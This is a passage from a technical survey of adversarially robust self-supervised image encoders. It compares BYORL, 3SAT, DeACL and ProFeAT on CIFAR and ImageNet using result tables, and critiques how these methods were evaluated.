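Five PGD steps are enough for pretraining with ACL and AdvCL. Gowal and colleagues varied the training attack on CIFAR-10 and found that five steps were not enough for BYORL. They used a ResNet-34 encoder with twice the usual number of channels and a perturbation limit of 8/255. AutoPGD is the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size.

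| Training attack | Steps | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5 | 85.26 | 1.05 |
| PGD | 10 | 81.44 | 37.88 |
| PGD | 20 | 80.29 | 42.58 |
| PGD | 40 | 79.60 | 43.41 |
| AutoPGD | 10 | 80.49 | 40.59 |
| AutoPGD | 20 | 80.53 | 43.27 |
| AutoPGD | 40 | 80.47 | 43.64 |
| AutoPGD | 60 | 80.69 | 43.64 |

With five attack steps, the encoder has the highest clean accuracy in the table but almost no robustness. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which the encoder learns to produce gradients that mislead a weak attack, even though damaging perturbations still exist within the allowed limit. They conclude that robust representation learning needs stronger attacks than supervised adversarial training does, and they use 40 steps of AutoPGD elsewhere. They did not test a contrastive loss in the same setup, so the table does not show whether the lack of negative examples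 is responsible.

The same weakness may help explain why RoCL did so badly when its seven-step attack used cosine similarity. It cannot be the whole explanation, because mean squared error worked well with the same number of steps.

Kim, Ha and colleagues (2022) propose a different remedy in *Effective Targeted Attacks for Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning*. They argue that without negatives, an untargeted attack pushes an image's features to an arbitrary place and teaches the encoder little. Their method, TARO, instead pulls each image towards another image in the batch that is similar and easily confused with it. Under SLF on CIFAR-10, this raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a BYOL-based ResNet-18 from 0.01% to 22.01%. With SimSiam, a relative of BYOL that has no slowly averaged copy, accuracy rose from 24.41% to 36.39%. In tests with PGD, a randomly chosen target gave SimSiam most of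 the gain. However, Gowal and colleagues exceeded 40% with untargeted attacks. Kim and colleagues trained with only ten steps, which probably explains part of the difference.

### BYORL on CIFAR-10

Gowal and colleagues tested BYORL with a stricter attack than PGD. It combines Square Attack and two versions of AutoPGD, all from AutoAttack, with MultiTargeted, which tries each wrong class in turn. This is not identical to AutoAttack, but the results should be roughly comparable. All figures in the table are for perturbations up to 8/255 and classifiers trained on all 50,000 labels.

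| Encoder | Extra unlabelled images | Test | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | None | ALF | 78.02 | 41.30 |
| ResNet-34, twice as wide | None | ALF | 80.80 | 43.24 |
| ResNet-34, four times as wide | None | ALF | 81.32 | 43.19 |
| ResNet-34, four times as wide | 500,000 | ALF | 84.96 | 52.75 |
| ResNet-34, four times as wide | 500,000 | SLF | 86.57 | 50.94 |

Removing the negatives did not make the encoder more robust than its contrastive counterparts. With CIFAR-10 images alone, BYORL's ResNet-34 is about as robust as ACL's smaller ResNet-18, which scored 40.91% under ALF, and less robust than DynACL, which scored 45.72%. Widening the network beyond a factor of two does not help. The extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images add 9.56 points.

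The second row also provides rare evidence of how much results vary between pretraining runs. It appears to use the same settings as the run with 40 steps of AutoPGD in the previous table, which scored 43.64%. If so, two runs with the same settings differed by 0.40 points, several times the gap between DynACL and DynACL-AIR on this dataset.

BYORL is designed mainly for training with few labels. The paper compares it with UAT-FT, which trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to assign pseudo-labels to the rest, and then runs supervised adversarial training on all the images. With 1% of the labels, or 500 images, BYORL was up to twice as accurate as UAT-FT under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. With all the labels, it was a few points behind. BYORL reached its peak accuracy with only 5% of the labels, which makes sense because they are used only to train a linear classifier on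 fixed features.

The paper's most striking claims concern $\ell_2$ attacks with a limit of 128/255, or about 0.5. With 500 labels, BYORL scored 65.43% using CIFAR-10 images alone and 75.50% with extra images. The best published results at the time used every label and were 69.24% without the extra images and 72.91% with them, so BYORL beat earlier work only with the extra images. With all labels it reached 77.61%. An ordinary BYOL encoder scored 0.05%, even with a classifier trained on adversarial images.

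Clean and robust accuracy were both fairly stable for colour distortion strengths between 0.1 and 0.5, though a strength of 0.3 would have given 0.34 points more robust accuracy than the 0.5 used throughout. Gowal and colleagues suggested weaker augmentation to cope with $\ell_\infty$ attacks two years before DynACL based its schedule on that idea, but they varied only the colour distortion, not the cropping.

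### ImageNet and transfer

BYORL is one of the few label-free methods with results on the full ImageNet dataset. Gowal and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50, four times the usual width, for 300 epochs on 128 processor cores. They do not state the image size. They set the perturbation limit at 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit, and tested with the two versions of AutoPGD, but not with Square Attack or MultiTargeted.

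| Share of labels | Labelled images, approx. | ALF clean | ALF robust | SLF clean | SLF robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,300,000 | 65.14 | 45.44 | 65.27 | 43.83 |
| 10% | 130,000 | 62.39 | 41.58 | 62.40 | 41.06 |
| 1% | 13,000 | 47.07 | 31.57 | 47.64 | 31.99 |

Supervised adversarial training had reached 39.7% at the same limit, and the best supervised method at the time had reached 47.00%. The 39.7% was measured against a weaker attack, so BYORL's lead over supervised adversarial training is larger than its 45.44% suggests. Cutting the labels by 90% lowers robust accuracy by less than four points, and cutting them by 99% lowers it by almost 14. The drop at 99% is much larger than on CIFAR-10, but 1% of ImageNet is only about 13 labelled images for each of its 1,000 classes.

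SLF and ALF give nearly the same robust accuracy here, and SLF is slightly ahead with 1% of the labels. Users can train a classifier on an encoder like this without further adversarial training.

Transfer from CIFAR-10 gave less consistent results. Gowal and colleagues write that BYORL's features transfer much better than those from pseudo-labelling. This holds on CIFAR-100, where BYORL scored 14.82% and UAT-FT 7.21% with all the labels and a limit of 8/255. On a reduced-size version of STL-10, however, the scores were 37.28% and 37.79%. STL-10 has nearly the same classes as CIFAR-10, so the pseudo-labels already match the new task, whereas label-free features have an advantage when the classes change.

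### How 3SAT attacks unaugmented images

3SAT, which Fang and colleagues presented at AAAI in 2025, keeps BYOL's clean training and adds a separate adversarial term. The clean term compares two augmented views, $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{x}^{+}$. The adversarial term uses the original image $x$:

$$L_{\mathrm{3SAT}}=\ell(\tilde{x}^{+},\tilde{x})+s(t)\,\ell(x,\,x+\delta),\qquad \delta=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x,\,x+\delta).$$

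Here $\ell(a,b)$ is the BYOL loss when the target network processes $a$ and the online network processes $b$. The attack therefore looks for a small change to a photograph that makes the online network's prediction differ from the target network's output for the unchanged photograph.

AdvCL also attacks the original image, but then trains the encoder to match the perturbed image with augmented views. In 3SAT, the perturbed image only has to match its own clean version. 3SAT thus handles augmentation and perturbation separately, with a clean term that trains the encoder to ignore cropping and colour changes and an adversarial term that trains it to ignore perturbations of unaugmented images, the kind used in testing. 3SAT takes roughly half as long to train as ACL and DynACL because it runs one attack per image instead of two.

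There was some reason to expect this pairing to do badly. When Fang and colleagues matched perturbed augmented views with clean augmented ones, the adversarial loss stayed high and clean accuracy suffered too. In RoCL's ablations, by contrast, robust accuracy fell by almost seven points when the perturbed view had to match the view it came from instead of the other augmented view. BYORL trains successfully on the harder pairing that Fang and colleagues tried, so the pairing alone cannot explain their failure. But BYORL's online network does not have to learn from clean views at the same time.

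### The collapse and the schedule that prevents it

3SAT fails if the adversarial term has its full weight from the start of training. Fang and colleagues observe that an image and its perturbed copy are so similar that the loss between them is far smaller than the loss between two augmented views. They argue that these easy pairs lead the encoder to a trivial solution early in training, and that an encoder has learned little about robustness if it becomes insensitive to perturbations before it can recognise anything.

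Gowal and colleagues' account of collapse is more convincing than the difference in size alone, since a small loss normally has little influence on the weights. Constant features are a perfect defence, and the encoder loses little by moving towards them early in training, when its features carry little information. The collapse was only partial. In Fang and colleagues' chart, the encoder trained without the schedule still classifies more than 40% of clean images correctly.

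Their remedy is to raise the weight of the adversarial term gradually:

$$s(t)=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{t-W}{K-W}\right),$$

where $t$ is the current epoch, $K$ the total number of epochs and $W$ the length of a warm-up without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, $W$ is 0 and $K$ is 1,000, so the weight is 0.25 at epoch 250 and almost 1 at the end. On CIFAR-100, $W$ is 200. The weight stays at zero for the first 200 epochs and reaches 0.5 at epoch 600.

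DynACL also shifts weight towards the adversarial loss, but it starts by weighting both losses equally and has to weaken the augmentation during training. 3SAT can keep its augmentation at full strength because the adversarial term never uses augmented images.

The warm-up test on CIFAR-100 used SLF and AutoAttack.

| Warm-up epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.06 | 24.96 |
| 200 (default) | 57.89 | 28.04 |
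| 400 | 57.87 | 29.01 |
| 600 | 59.08 | 28.86 |
| 800 | 60.68 | 27.14 |

A warm-up of 200 epochs adds 6.83 points of clean accuracy and 3.08 of robust accuracy. Longer warm-ups change robust accuracy by less than two points. With 800 epochs of warm-up (the last row), the encoder trains on adversarial images only in the last fifth of pretraining, yet it has the highest clean accuracy in the table and is within two points of the best robust accuracy. Most of the robustness seems to come from a fairly short period of adversarial training on an encoder that already has good features. Skipping the attack during the warm-up would also avoid most of the computation the attack requires. Fang and colleagues did not report the same test on CIFAR-10, where they use no warm-up.

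### One set of normalisation parameters

3SAT passes clean and perturbed images through the same batch normalisation layers. Fang and colleagues also trained a version with ACL's dual normalisation and tested each branch under SLF, presumably on CIFAR-10.

| Normalisation | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Dual, clean branch | 85.68 | 15.61 |
| Dual, adversarial branch | 72.37 | 38.42 |
| Single (3SAT) | 89.14 | 49.73 |

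The single set beats both branches on both measures. In ACL, by contrast, using a single set lowered the dual stream's robust accuracy by 12.72 points. The two findings are compatible because ACL's loss never compares a clean image with a perturbed one, whereas 3SAT's adversarial term directly penalises any difference between them. A penalty of this kind also restored the performance of a fully shared network in Zhang and colleagues' supervised tests. Fang and colleagues cite an earlier version of that work for the claim that dual normalisation is unnecessary.

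### Does 3SAT beat supervised adversarial training?

The table compares Fang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 with the best earlier results they list. Each cell gives accuracy under AutoAttack, then clean accuracy.

| Test | Labels used | 3SAT | Best earlier label-free pretraining listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLF | 100% | 49.73 / 89.14 | 45.17 / 78.08 (DynACL-AIR) |
| ALF | 100% | 54.81 / 88.23 | 46.01 / 77.42 (DynACL-AIR) |
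| AFF | 100% | 66.79 / 93.55 | 50.60 / 82.14 (DynACL-AIR) |
| AFF | 10% | 60.64 / 90.11 | 48.56 / 78.34 (DynACL++) |
| AFF | 1% | 52.25 / 83.33 | 46.95 / 76.77 (DynACL++) |

The SLF comparison omits DynACL++, which scored 46.46%. Including it reduces 3SAT's lead from the 4.56 points that Fang and colleagues report to 3.27. In the same test, 3SAT leads DynACL-AIR by 7.59 points on CIFAR-100 (28.04% against 20.45%) but by only 0.54 on STL-10 (48.20% against 47.66%). 3SAT's clean accuracy is more than 11 points higher on all three datasets.

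Fang and colleagues compare 3SAT with Sehwag and colleagues' supervised ResNet-18, which they describe as the leading ResNet-18 on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences tested with AutoAttack. The supervised model has 55.54% robust accuracy and 84.59% clean accuracy. 3SAT's robust accuracy is 66.79%, which is 11.25 points higher, so even a supervised ResNet-18 several points stronger would still be less robust. Based on this comparison, Fang and colleagues call self-supervised adversarial training "a superior method for improving model robustness".

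However, the frozen 3SAT encoder does not beat the supervised network, as its SLF and ALF scores are both below 55.54%. 3SAT leads only under AFF, where it too undergoes supervised adversarial training with real labels. If the result holds, it would show that label-free pretraining followed by supervised adversarial training beats supervised adversarial training alone, but not that labels are unnecessary.

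The AFF result also differs sharply from earlier work. Supervised adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy, and all the other fine-tuned ResNet-18s in Fang and colleagues' comparison have clean accuracy below 83%. 3SAT reaches 93.55%, higher even than the 92.82% of the undefended ResNet-18 in RoCL's tests. Compared with ALF, 25 epochs of full fine-tuning raised 3SAT's clean accuracy by 5.32 points and its robust accuracy by 11.98 points. For DynACL, moving from ALF to AFF added less than five points of robust accuracy. With 5,000 labels, 3SAT is already five points more robust than a supervised network trained with all 50,000 labels and additional generated images.

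The frozen-encoder results are less surprising because BYORL had scored 50.94% under SLF and 52.75% under ALF. However, BYORL used a much larger network and added ten times as many images as CIFAR-10 contains.

The training attack is another reason for caution. 3SAT's loss has the same form as BYORL's, and 3SAT trains with five-step PGD, the setting at which BYORL kept its clean accuracy but lost its robustness. 3SAT does differ in important ways, because it attacks unaugmented images and introduces the adversarial term gradually. Gradient masking should also distort AutoAttack's results less than PGD's, and a test of this kind revealed the weakness of BYORL's five-step encoder. Still, a defence trained this way needs more than one kind of test.

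Fang and colleagues give a single AutoAttack score for each setting, without separate results for the four attacks, so readers cannot compare Square Attack with the gradient-based ones as they can in Xu and colleagues' breakdown for DynACL. They also do not test adversarial images built against another network, or check that accuracy falls to zero as the perturbation limit grows. They do plot the loss around an image and find it flatter for 3SAT than for DynACL++, but a flat surface can also mean that the gradients are too small to guide an attack. They do not state the perturbation limit of their AutoAttack tests, though the results are comparable with earlier ones only if it was 8/255.

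A second gap is that the cause of the improvement is unclear. Fang and colleagues don't report what their fine-tuning procedure achieves when it starts from random weights, an ordinary BYOL encoder or DynACL's published encoder. If any of these also scored far above its usual result, the fine-tuning would explain the improvement, not 3SAT. They also report no repeated runs, although chance variation is very unlikely to explain a difference of 11 points.

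A few of the baseline figures contain errors, though these don't affect 3SAT's own results. RoCL's ALF score under AutoAttack is given as 8.72%, which is its SLF score on CIFAR-100. TARO's results are miscited to Gowal and Huang, and its ALF score is given as 37.25%, although Kim and colleagues reported 39.25%.

Fang and colleagues published their code, so an outside test of the fine-tuned network could settle the matter quickly. The tester would run the standard version of AutoAttack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and report the accuracy after each attack. The limit of 8/255 has to apply to pixel values between 0 and 1. Image-processing code often first divides the pixels by a standard deviation of about 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and a limit of 8/255 on that scale would allow changes of only about 2/255 in the image. The batch normalisation layers also have to use their stored statistics, not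 those of the test batch. Nothing in the paper suggests that either setting was wrong.

A score well below 66.79% under those conditions would refute the claim, because the network misclassifies each adversarial image found. A matching score would confirm the published figure. Attacks designed for this network, such as MultiTargeted with many restarts or one aimed directly at the encoder's features, would then show how much of the robustness is real.

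## Two-stage methods that distil a standard encoder: DeACL and ProFeAT

3SAT begins with little or no adversarial training and adds it gradually. DeACL (decoupled adversarial contrastive learning) and ProFeAT (projected feature adversarial training) go further and split pretraining into two stages. The first stage trains an encoder without labels or adversarial training. The second freezes that encoder as a "teacher" and trains another encoder, the "student", to reproduce its features, a process known as distillation. The student also learns to keep those features steady when an attacker perturbs the image. Users keep only the student.

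### Why two stages can be easier than one

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced DeACL in 2022, argue that earlier methods try to solve two hard problems at once. The encoder has to find features that distinguish images and protect those features from attack while they are still changing. A frozen teacher removes this difficulty by giving each image a fixed target, which replaces the class label in adversarial training. For a ResNet-18, the target is a vector of 512 numbers.

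The two problems also call for different training settings, so a method that combines them has to compromise.

| Setting | Ordinary contrastive learning | Supervised adversarial training | RoCL and ACL | AdvCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Augmentation | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong for clean views, weak for adversarial ones |
| Projector | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
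| Protection against collapse | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Weight decay penalizes large weights to limit overfitting, to which adversarial training is especially prone. DeACL uses the settings in the first column for its first stage and those in the second column for its second. It attacks images only in the second stage, which lasts about 100 epochs, so it needs much less compute than joint training.

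ACL's procedure for training with few labels already had a similar structure, since a classifier trained without attacks supplied pseudo-labels for a later round of adversarial training. DeACL replaces those pseudo-labels with feature vectors and needs no labels.

### DeACL's second stage

The first stage is 1,000 epochs of SimCLR. In the second, let $T$ be the frozen teacher and $S$ the student, both without a projector. The student minimises

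$$L_{\mathrm{DeACL}}=-\,\mathrm{sim}\big(S(x),T(x)\big)-\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(S(x^{\mathrm{adv}}),S(x)\big),$$

with $\lambda=2$. The first term pulls the student's features for a clean image towards the teacher's. The second pulls its features for the perturbed image towards its own features for the clean one. The loss has the same structure as TRADES, with the teacher's vector in place of the label and cosine similarity in place of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

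The attack looks for the perturbation that takes the student furthest from its target:

$$x^{\mathrm{adv}}=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{sim}\big(S(x'),T(x)\big).$$

PGD takes five steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. The attack measures distance from the teacher's vector, whereas the second loss term measures distance from the student's clean features. These two measures are compatible because angles between vectors obey a triangle inequality. If the student's clean features are 20 degrees from the teacher's vector and its perturbed features are 15 degrees from the clean ones, the perturbed features can be at most 35 degrees from the teacher's vector.

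The second stage uses only weak augmentation, which mirrors images and shifts them by padding and cropping. It also needs no negatives, because different images have different targets and constant features would therefore give a high loss.

Like DeACL, BYORL trains with cosine similarity and no negatives, but it ended up with almost no robustness when its attack took only five steps. DeACL does well with five steps, so the lack of negatives cannot be the whole reason for BYORL's failure. DeACL's fixed targets and mild augmentation probably make a short attack sufficient.

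### What DeACL achieved, and which settings mattered

Zhang and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 with perturbations up to 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | CIFAR-10 AA | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-100 AA | CIFAR-100 PGD | CIFAR-100 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLF | 45.31 | 53.95 | 80.17 | 20.34 | 30.74 | 52.79 |
| AFF | 50.39 | 54.18 | 83.95 | 25.48 | 29.65 | 59.86 |

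Under SLF on CIFAR-10, DeACL is 2.74 points more accurate than AdvCL against AutoAttack, without using the extra ImageNet data that AdvCL relies on. On CIFAR-100, its AutoAttack accuracy is only 0.56 points higher, but its clean accuracy is 4.45 points higher. A year later, DynACL reached almost the same AutoAttack accuracy as DeACL on CIFAR-10. PGD overstates DeACL's robustness even more than AdvCL's, since DeACL classifies 8.64% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under PGD but not under AutoAttack.

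Changing one setting of the second stage at a time shows how much DeACL depends on them. These results are for SLF on CIFAR-10.

| Second stage | AA | PGD | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeACL's settings | 45.31 | 53.95 | 80.17 |
| Weight decay of 0.000001 | 34.77 | 40.45 | 81.88 |
| Weight decay of 0.0001 | 43.26 | 52.39 | 80.21 |
| Strong augmentation of all images | 6.93 | 17.43 | 48.12 |
| Strong augmentation of clean images only | 34.47 | 45.45 | 74.85 |
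| Strong augmentation of adversarial images only | 7.62 | 18.36 | 79.93 |
| Projector added | 42.48 | 50.60 | 78.80 |
| Contrastive loss added | 34.18 | 39.32 | 72.19 |
| Student starts from random weights | 44.63 | 54.06 | 79.47 |

DeACL's accuracy under AutoAttack drops by more than ten points, to below ACL's 39.13%, when it uses the same weight decay as RoCL and ACL. Some of its lead may therefore come from better settings. Zhang and colleagues concede that a similar search for settings could also improve the single-stage methods, although weight decay this strong might not work in the contrastive part of those methods. Strong augmentation also harms DeACL, which agrees with what Luo and colleagues later found for ACL.

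In the paper's supplement, Zhang and colleagues vary the weight $\lambda$ of the robustness term.

| $\lambda$ | Clean | PGD | AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.81 | 51.63 | 41.50 |
| 2 (default) | 80.17 | 53.95 | 45.31 |
| 3 | 78.11 | 54.51 | 45.61 |
| 5 | 75.70 | 55.10 | 44.82 |

Someone who tuned $\lambda$ with PGD would choose 5, which gives lower AutoAttack accuracy than the default and reduces clean accuracy by almost 4.5 points.

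They also tried a simpler loss that matches the perturbed image's vector directly to the teacher's. Clean accuracy rose to 82.68%, but AutoAttack accuracy was only 41.50%. The same AutoAttack figure is reported for $\lambda=1$, so one of the two may be a copying error. Replacing cosine similarity with the Kullback–Leibler divergence reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing.

The choice of teacher changed the student's accuracy under AutoAttack by up to about five points. The two contrastive teachers, MoCo v2 and SimCLR, produced students with 46.29% and 45.31%, compared with 44.14% for BYOL, 43.65% for VICReg and 41.31% for Barlow Twins, which don't use negatives. VICReg's student had the best clean accuracy, at 82.10%. Zhang and colleagues infer that contrastive teachers tend to produce more robust students, but two contrastive teachers and three others are too few to confirm this.

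On training length, the DeACL paper reports only accuracy curves for the second stage. In these curves, a student that starts from the teacher's weights improves faster in the early epochs than one that does not, then keeps a small lead. The paper does not vary the length of the first stage, which the ProFeAT paper later did.

### The conflict between copying the teacher and resisting attack

DeACL gains little from larger networks. In *ProFeAT*, Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024) replaced DeACL's ResNet-18 with a Wide-ResNet-34-10, which has about four times as many weights. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy under SLF rose from 21.91% to 23.82%, while a supervised TRADES network of the larger size reached 25.72%.

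Addepalli and colleagues argue that the teacher's features make distillation harder. SimCLR trains the teacher to recognise individual images, so the information that separates classes may occupy only a small part of its output. A loss that rewards overall similarity would then give that information little weight. The teacher also relies on patterns that an attacker can easily change, which a robust student cannot use. When they adversarially trained a linear classifier on an undefended encoder, the classifier's robust accuracy was 0%.

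They then trained students with different teachers and measured how closely each student's features matched its teacher's. They measured robust accuracy with GAMA, a gradient-based attack that gives results close to AutoAttack's in less time. All the networks are Wide-ResNet-34-10s on CIFAR-100.

| Teacher | Projector on student | Clean | Robust | Feature similarity to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
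| SimCLR, undefended | No | 50.71 | 24.63 | 0.78 |
| SimCLR, undefended | Yes | 57.51 | 24.10 | 0.18 |
| Supervised TRADES | No | 54.86 | 27.17 | 0.94 |

A student trained without attacks had a similarity of 0.94 to the SimCLR teacher. Adversarial training lowered this to 0.78, and replacing the teacher with a robust one brought it back to 0.94. This is good evidence that copying an undefended teacher conflicts with robustness. The higher accuracy in the last row is harder to interpret, because the TRADES teacher was trained with class labels as well as adversarial examples. Using a robust teacher trained without labels, such as a DynACL encoder, would separate the two effects.

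Work on supervised distillation suggests the same. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) studies certified training, which aims to produce networks that a program can prove resistant to small perturbations. Students distilled from undefended teachers had markedly lower certified accuracy than those distilled from robust teachers.

Addepalli and colleagues loosen the match by adding a projector to the student and comparing the projector's output with the teacher's. The student's own features can then differ from the teacher's, and in the test above their similarity fell to 0.18. Clean accuracy rose by 6.80 points, but robust accuracy fell slightly. In a test without attacks, a student with a projector reached 73.14% accuracy, compared with its teacher's 70.85%.

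### ProFeAT's losses, attack and augmentations

ProFeAT reuses the projector from the teacher's SimCLR training. The same projector $P$ sits on both networks and stays frozen during the second stage. The method applies DeACL's type of loss twice, once to the features and once to the projector's outputs:

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\mathrm{feat}}&=-\,\mathrm{sim}\big(S(x),T(x)\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{sim}\big(S(x^{\mathrm{adv}}),S(x)\big),\\
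L_{\mathrm{proj}}&=-\,\mathrm{sim}\big(P(S(x)),P(T(x))\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{sim}\big(P(S(x^{\mathrm{adv}})),P(S(x))\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The full loss is the average of the two, with $\beta=8$.

ProFeAT applies both the teacher-agreement term and the robustness term at the projector and at the features. In principle, agreement could be applied only at the projector, where it constrains the features less, and robustness only at the features, which a later classifier will use. But when Addepalli and colleagues trained with only those two terms, robust accuracy was 1.38%, and raising $\beta$ tenfold or more made the encoder collapse instead of making it robust. Using both terms in both places avoids these failures, though it keeps some direct pressure on the encoder to copy the teacher's features.

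The attack also combines the two places. It lowers the similarity between the teacher and student at the projector, plus the similarity between the student's clean and perturbed features:

$$x^{\mathrm{adv}}=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big[\mathrm{sim}\big(P(S(x')),P(T(x))\big)+\mathrm{sim}\big(S(x'),S(x)\big)\Big].$$

Finally, the teacher and student receive different versions of an image. The teacher's version has only the usual padding and cropping, so the teacher's features are a reliable target. The student's version also goes through AutoAugment, a preset collection of colour and geometric distortions that makes the attacks more varied.

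Adding these changes to DeACL separately shows what each contributes. The results are again for CIFAR-100, a Wide-ResNet-34-10 and GAMA.

| Added to DeACL | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.90 | 24.66 |
| Projector | 57.66 | 25.04 |
| New augmentations | 52.83 | 27.13 |
| New attack | 51.80 | 24.77 |
| New augmentations and attack | 55.35 | 27.86 |
| Projector and new augmentations | 62.01 | 26.89 |
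| All three (ProFeAT) | 61.05 | 27.41 |

The projector mainly raises clean accuracy, while the augmentations mainly raise robustness. The most robust encoder in the table has no projector. Using the same AutoAugment version of the image for both networks still gave 60.76% clean and 27.21% robust accuracy. Giving the teacher a more mildly augmented image therefore matters little, and most of the benefit comes from the student's stronger augmentation.

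DeACL's ablations had found both a projector and strong augmentation harmful. Those tests used SimCLR's strong augmentation, with heavy cropping and blur, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A projector's effect also depends on how it is set up. When Addepalli and colleagues put the frozen SimCLR projector on the student but not on the teacher, clean accuracy fell from 55.35% to 40.43%. A new, trainable projector on the student alone raised it to 63.07%, with robust accuracy of 26.57%. When both networks shared one trainable projector, its outputs collapsed and the benefit disappeared.

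### Gains on larger networks

Addepalli and colleagues compared DeACL and ProFeAT under SLF, using the same SimCLR teacher for both methods with each network and dataset. They also gave their TRADES baseline a new linear classifier.

| Network | Method | CIFAR-10 AA | PGD | Clean | CIFAR-100 AA | PGD | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TRADES, supervised | 47.60 | 49.35 | 83.74 | 23.14 | 26.22 | 59.07 |
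| ResNet-18 | DeACL | 48.15 | 52.97 | 80.05 | 21.91 | 30.92 | 51.53 |
| ResNet-18 | ProFeAT | 47.02 | 49.55 | 81.68 | 22.61 | 27.95 | 53.47 |
| Wide-ResNet-34-10 | TRADES, supervised | 51.59 | 54.29 | 85.50 | 25.72 | 28.86 | 59.87 |
| Wide-ResNet-34-10 | DeACL | 48.85 | 57.09 | 83.83 | 23.82 | 32.66 | 52.92 |
| Wide-ResNet-34-10 | ProFeAT | 51.95 | 54.50 | 87.62 | 26.81 | 31.96 | 61.08 |

On the larger network, ProFeAT is about three points more robust than DeACL against AutoAttack on both datasets, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is more than eight points higher. On a ResNet-18, the benefit is small, and DeACL is 1.13 points more robust on CIFAR-10. Under PGD, DeACL scores higher in all four comparisons, including the three where it scores lower under AutoAttack.

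ProFeAT also slightly outperforms supervised TRADES, a 2019 method, on the Wide-ResNet, by 0.36 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.09 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, however, it still scores lower than Sehwag and colleagues' smaller supervised ResNet-18.

The pattern holds for two other networks on CIFAR-100. ProFeAT raised AutoAttack accuracy from 23.00% to 25.86% with a ResNet-50, and from 17.49% to 21.52% with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer whose teacher was trained on ImageNet. The transformer has more than seven times as many weights as a ResNet-18 but is less robust than ProFeAT's ResNet-18, so a larger network is not necessarily more robust.

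ProFeAT's features also transfer better than DeACL's. A Wide-ResNet pretrained on CIFAR-10 with ProFeAT reached 31.65% accuracy on STL-10 under SLF and AutoAttack, compared with 28.43% for DeACL. After full fine-tuning, ProFeAT reached 36.04% under GAMA and DeACL reached 28.34%. Shortening ProFeAT's training attack from five steps to two lowered its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only 0.66 points.

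### How much depends on the teacher

A two-stage method inherits the weaknesses of its first stage. Addepalli and colleagues stopped the teacher's SimCLR training at different points and distilled a ProFeAT student from each version.

| Teacher's epochs | Teacher clean | Student clean | Student robust (GAMA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.73 | 49.37 | 20.86 |
| 200 | 65.43 | 56.16 | 24.15 |
| 500 | 69.27 | 59.62 | 26.75 |
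| 1,000 | 70.85 | 61.05 | 27.41 |

A better teacher produces a more robust student, even though the undefended teacher is not robust itself. Most of the gain comes in the first 500 epochs.

Clean accuracy does not fully determine how good a teacher is. Teachers trained with SimSiam and DINO, two methods without negatives, had almost the same clean accuracy (68.60% and 68.75%), but their students' robust accuracies were 26.69% and 24.80%. Addepalli and colleagues warn against ranking the methods on these figures, since they tuned only SimCLR. Tuning may matter a good deal. When they ran DeACL with their own teacher, it scored 48.15% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 2.84 points more than its original paper reports, though differences in how they trained the linear classifier could explain part of that increase.

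An independent test on larger encoders gave much worse results. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński et al., 2024) applied DeACL to a ViT-B/16 pretrained with DINO on ImageNet, and used ImageNet for the second stage too. It tested the resulting encoder with two attacks, both with a perturbation size of 8/255. EmbedAttack moves an image's features as far as possible from their original position without using the classifier, while the usual PGD attack raises the classifier's loss.

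| Test dataset | Clean | EmbedAttack | PGD on the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91 | 73 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72 | 55 | 3 |
| STL-10 | 97 | 83 | 23 |

DeACL's loss trains the encoder against attacks like EmbedAttack, and the encoder resists them well. But an attacker with access to the classifier can succeed with a smaller movement of the features, in a direction that changes the predicted class. The same problem appeared in other tasks. For depth estimation, the error under an attack on the task itself was 1.71 with DeACL and 1.79 without it.

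Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between training and test images. DeACL helped noticeably only on STL-10, whose labelled images come from ImageNet. The ProFeAT results fit this explanation, since a DeACL student with the same architecture and an ImageNet teacher kept 17.49% accuracy on CIFAR-100, presumably after distillation on CIFAR-100 images. The perturbation limit may also have contributed, because 4/255 is the usual choice for ImageNet models. In their summary of DeACL, the pretrained encoder generates the adversarial images, whereas the original method attacks the student. If their code did the same, the student trained against perturbations made for a different network.

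### Hardening encoders that other systems already use

ProFeAT can let the student's features drift from the teacher's because a user will train a new classifier afterwards. The student does not have this freedom when existing software depends on the teacher's features. A common example of such a teacher is CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match photographs with their captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing the image's features with those of written class names, which is called zero-shot classification. It also supplies the visual input to language models such as LLaVA.

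Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, harden it with FARE, whose loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|S(x+\delta)-T(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

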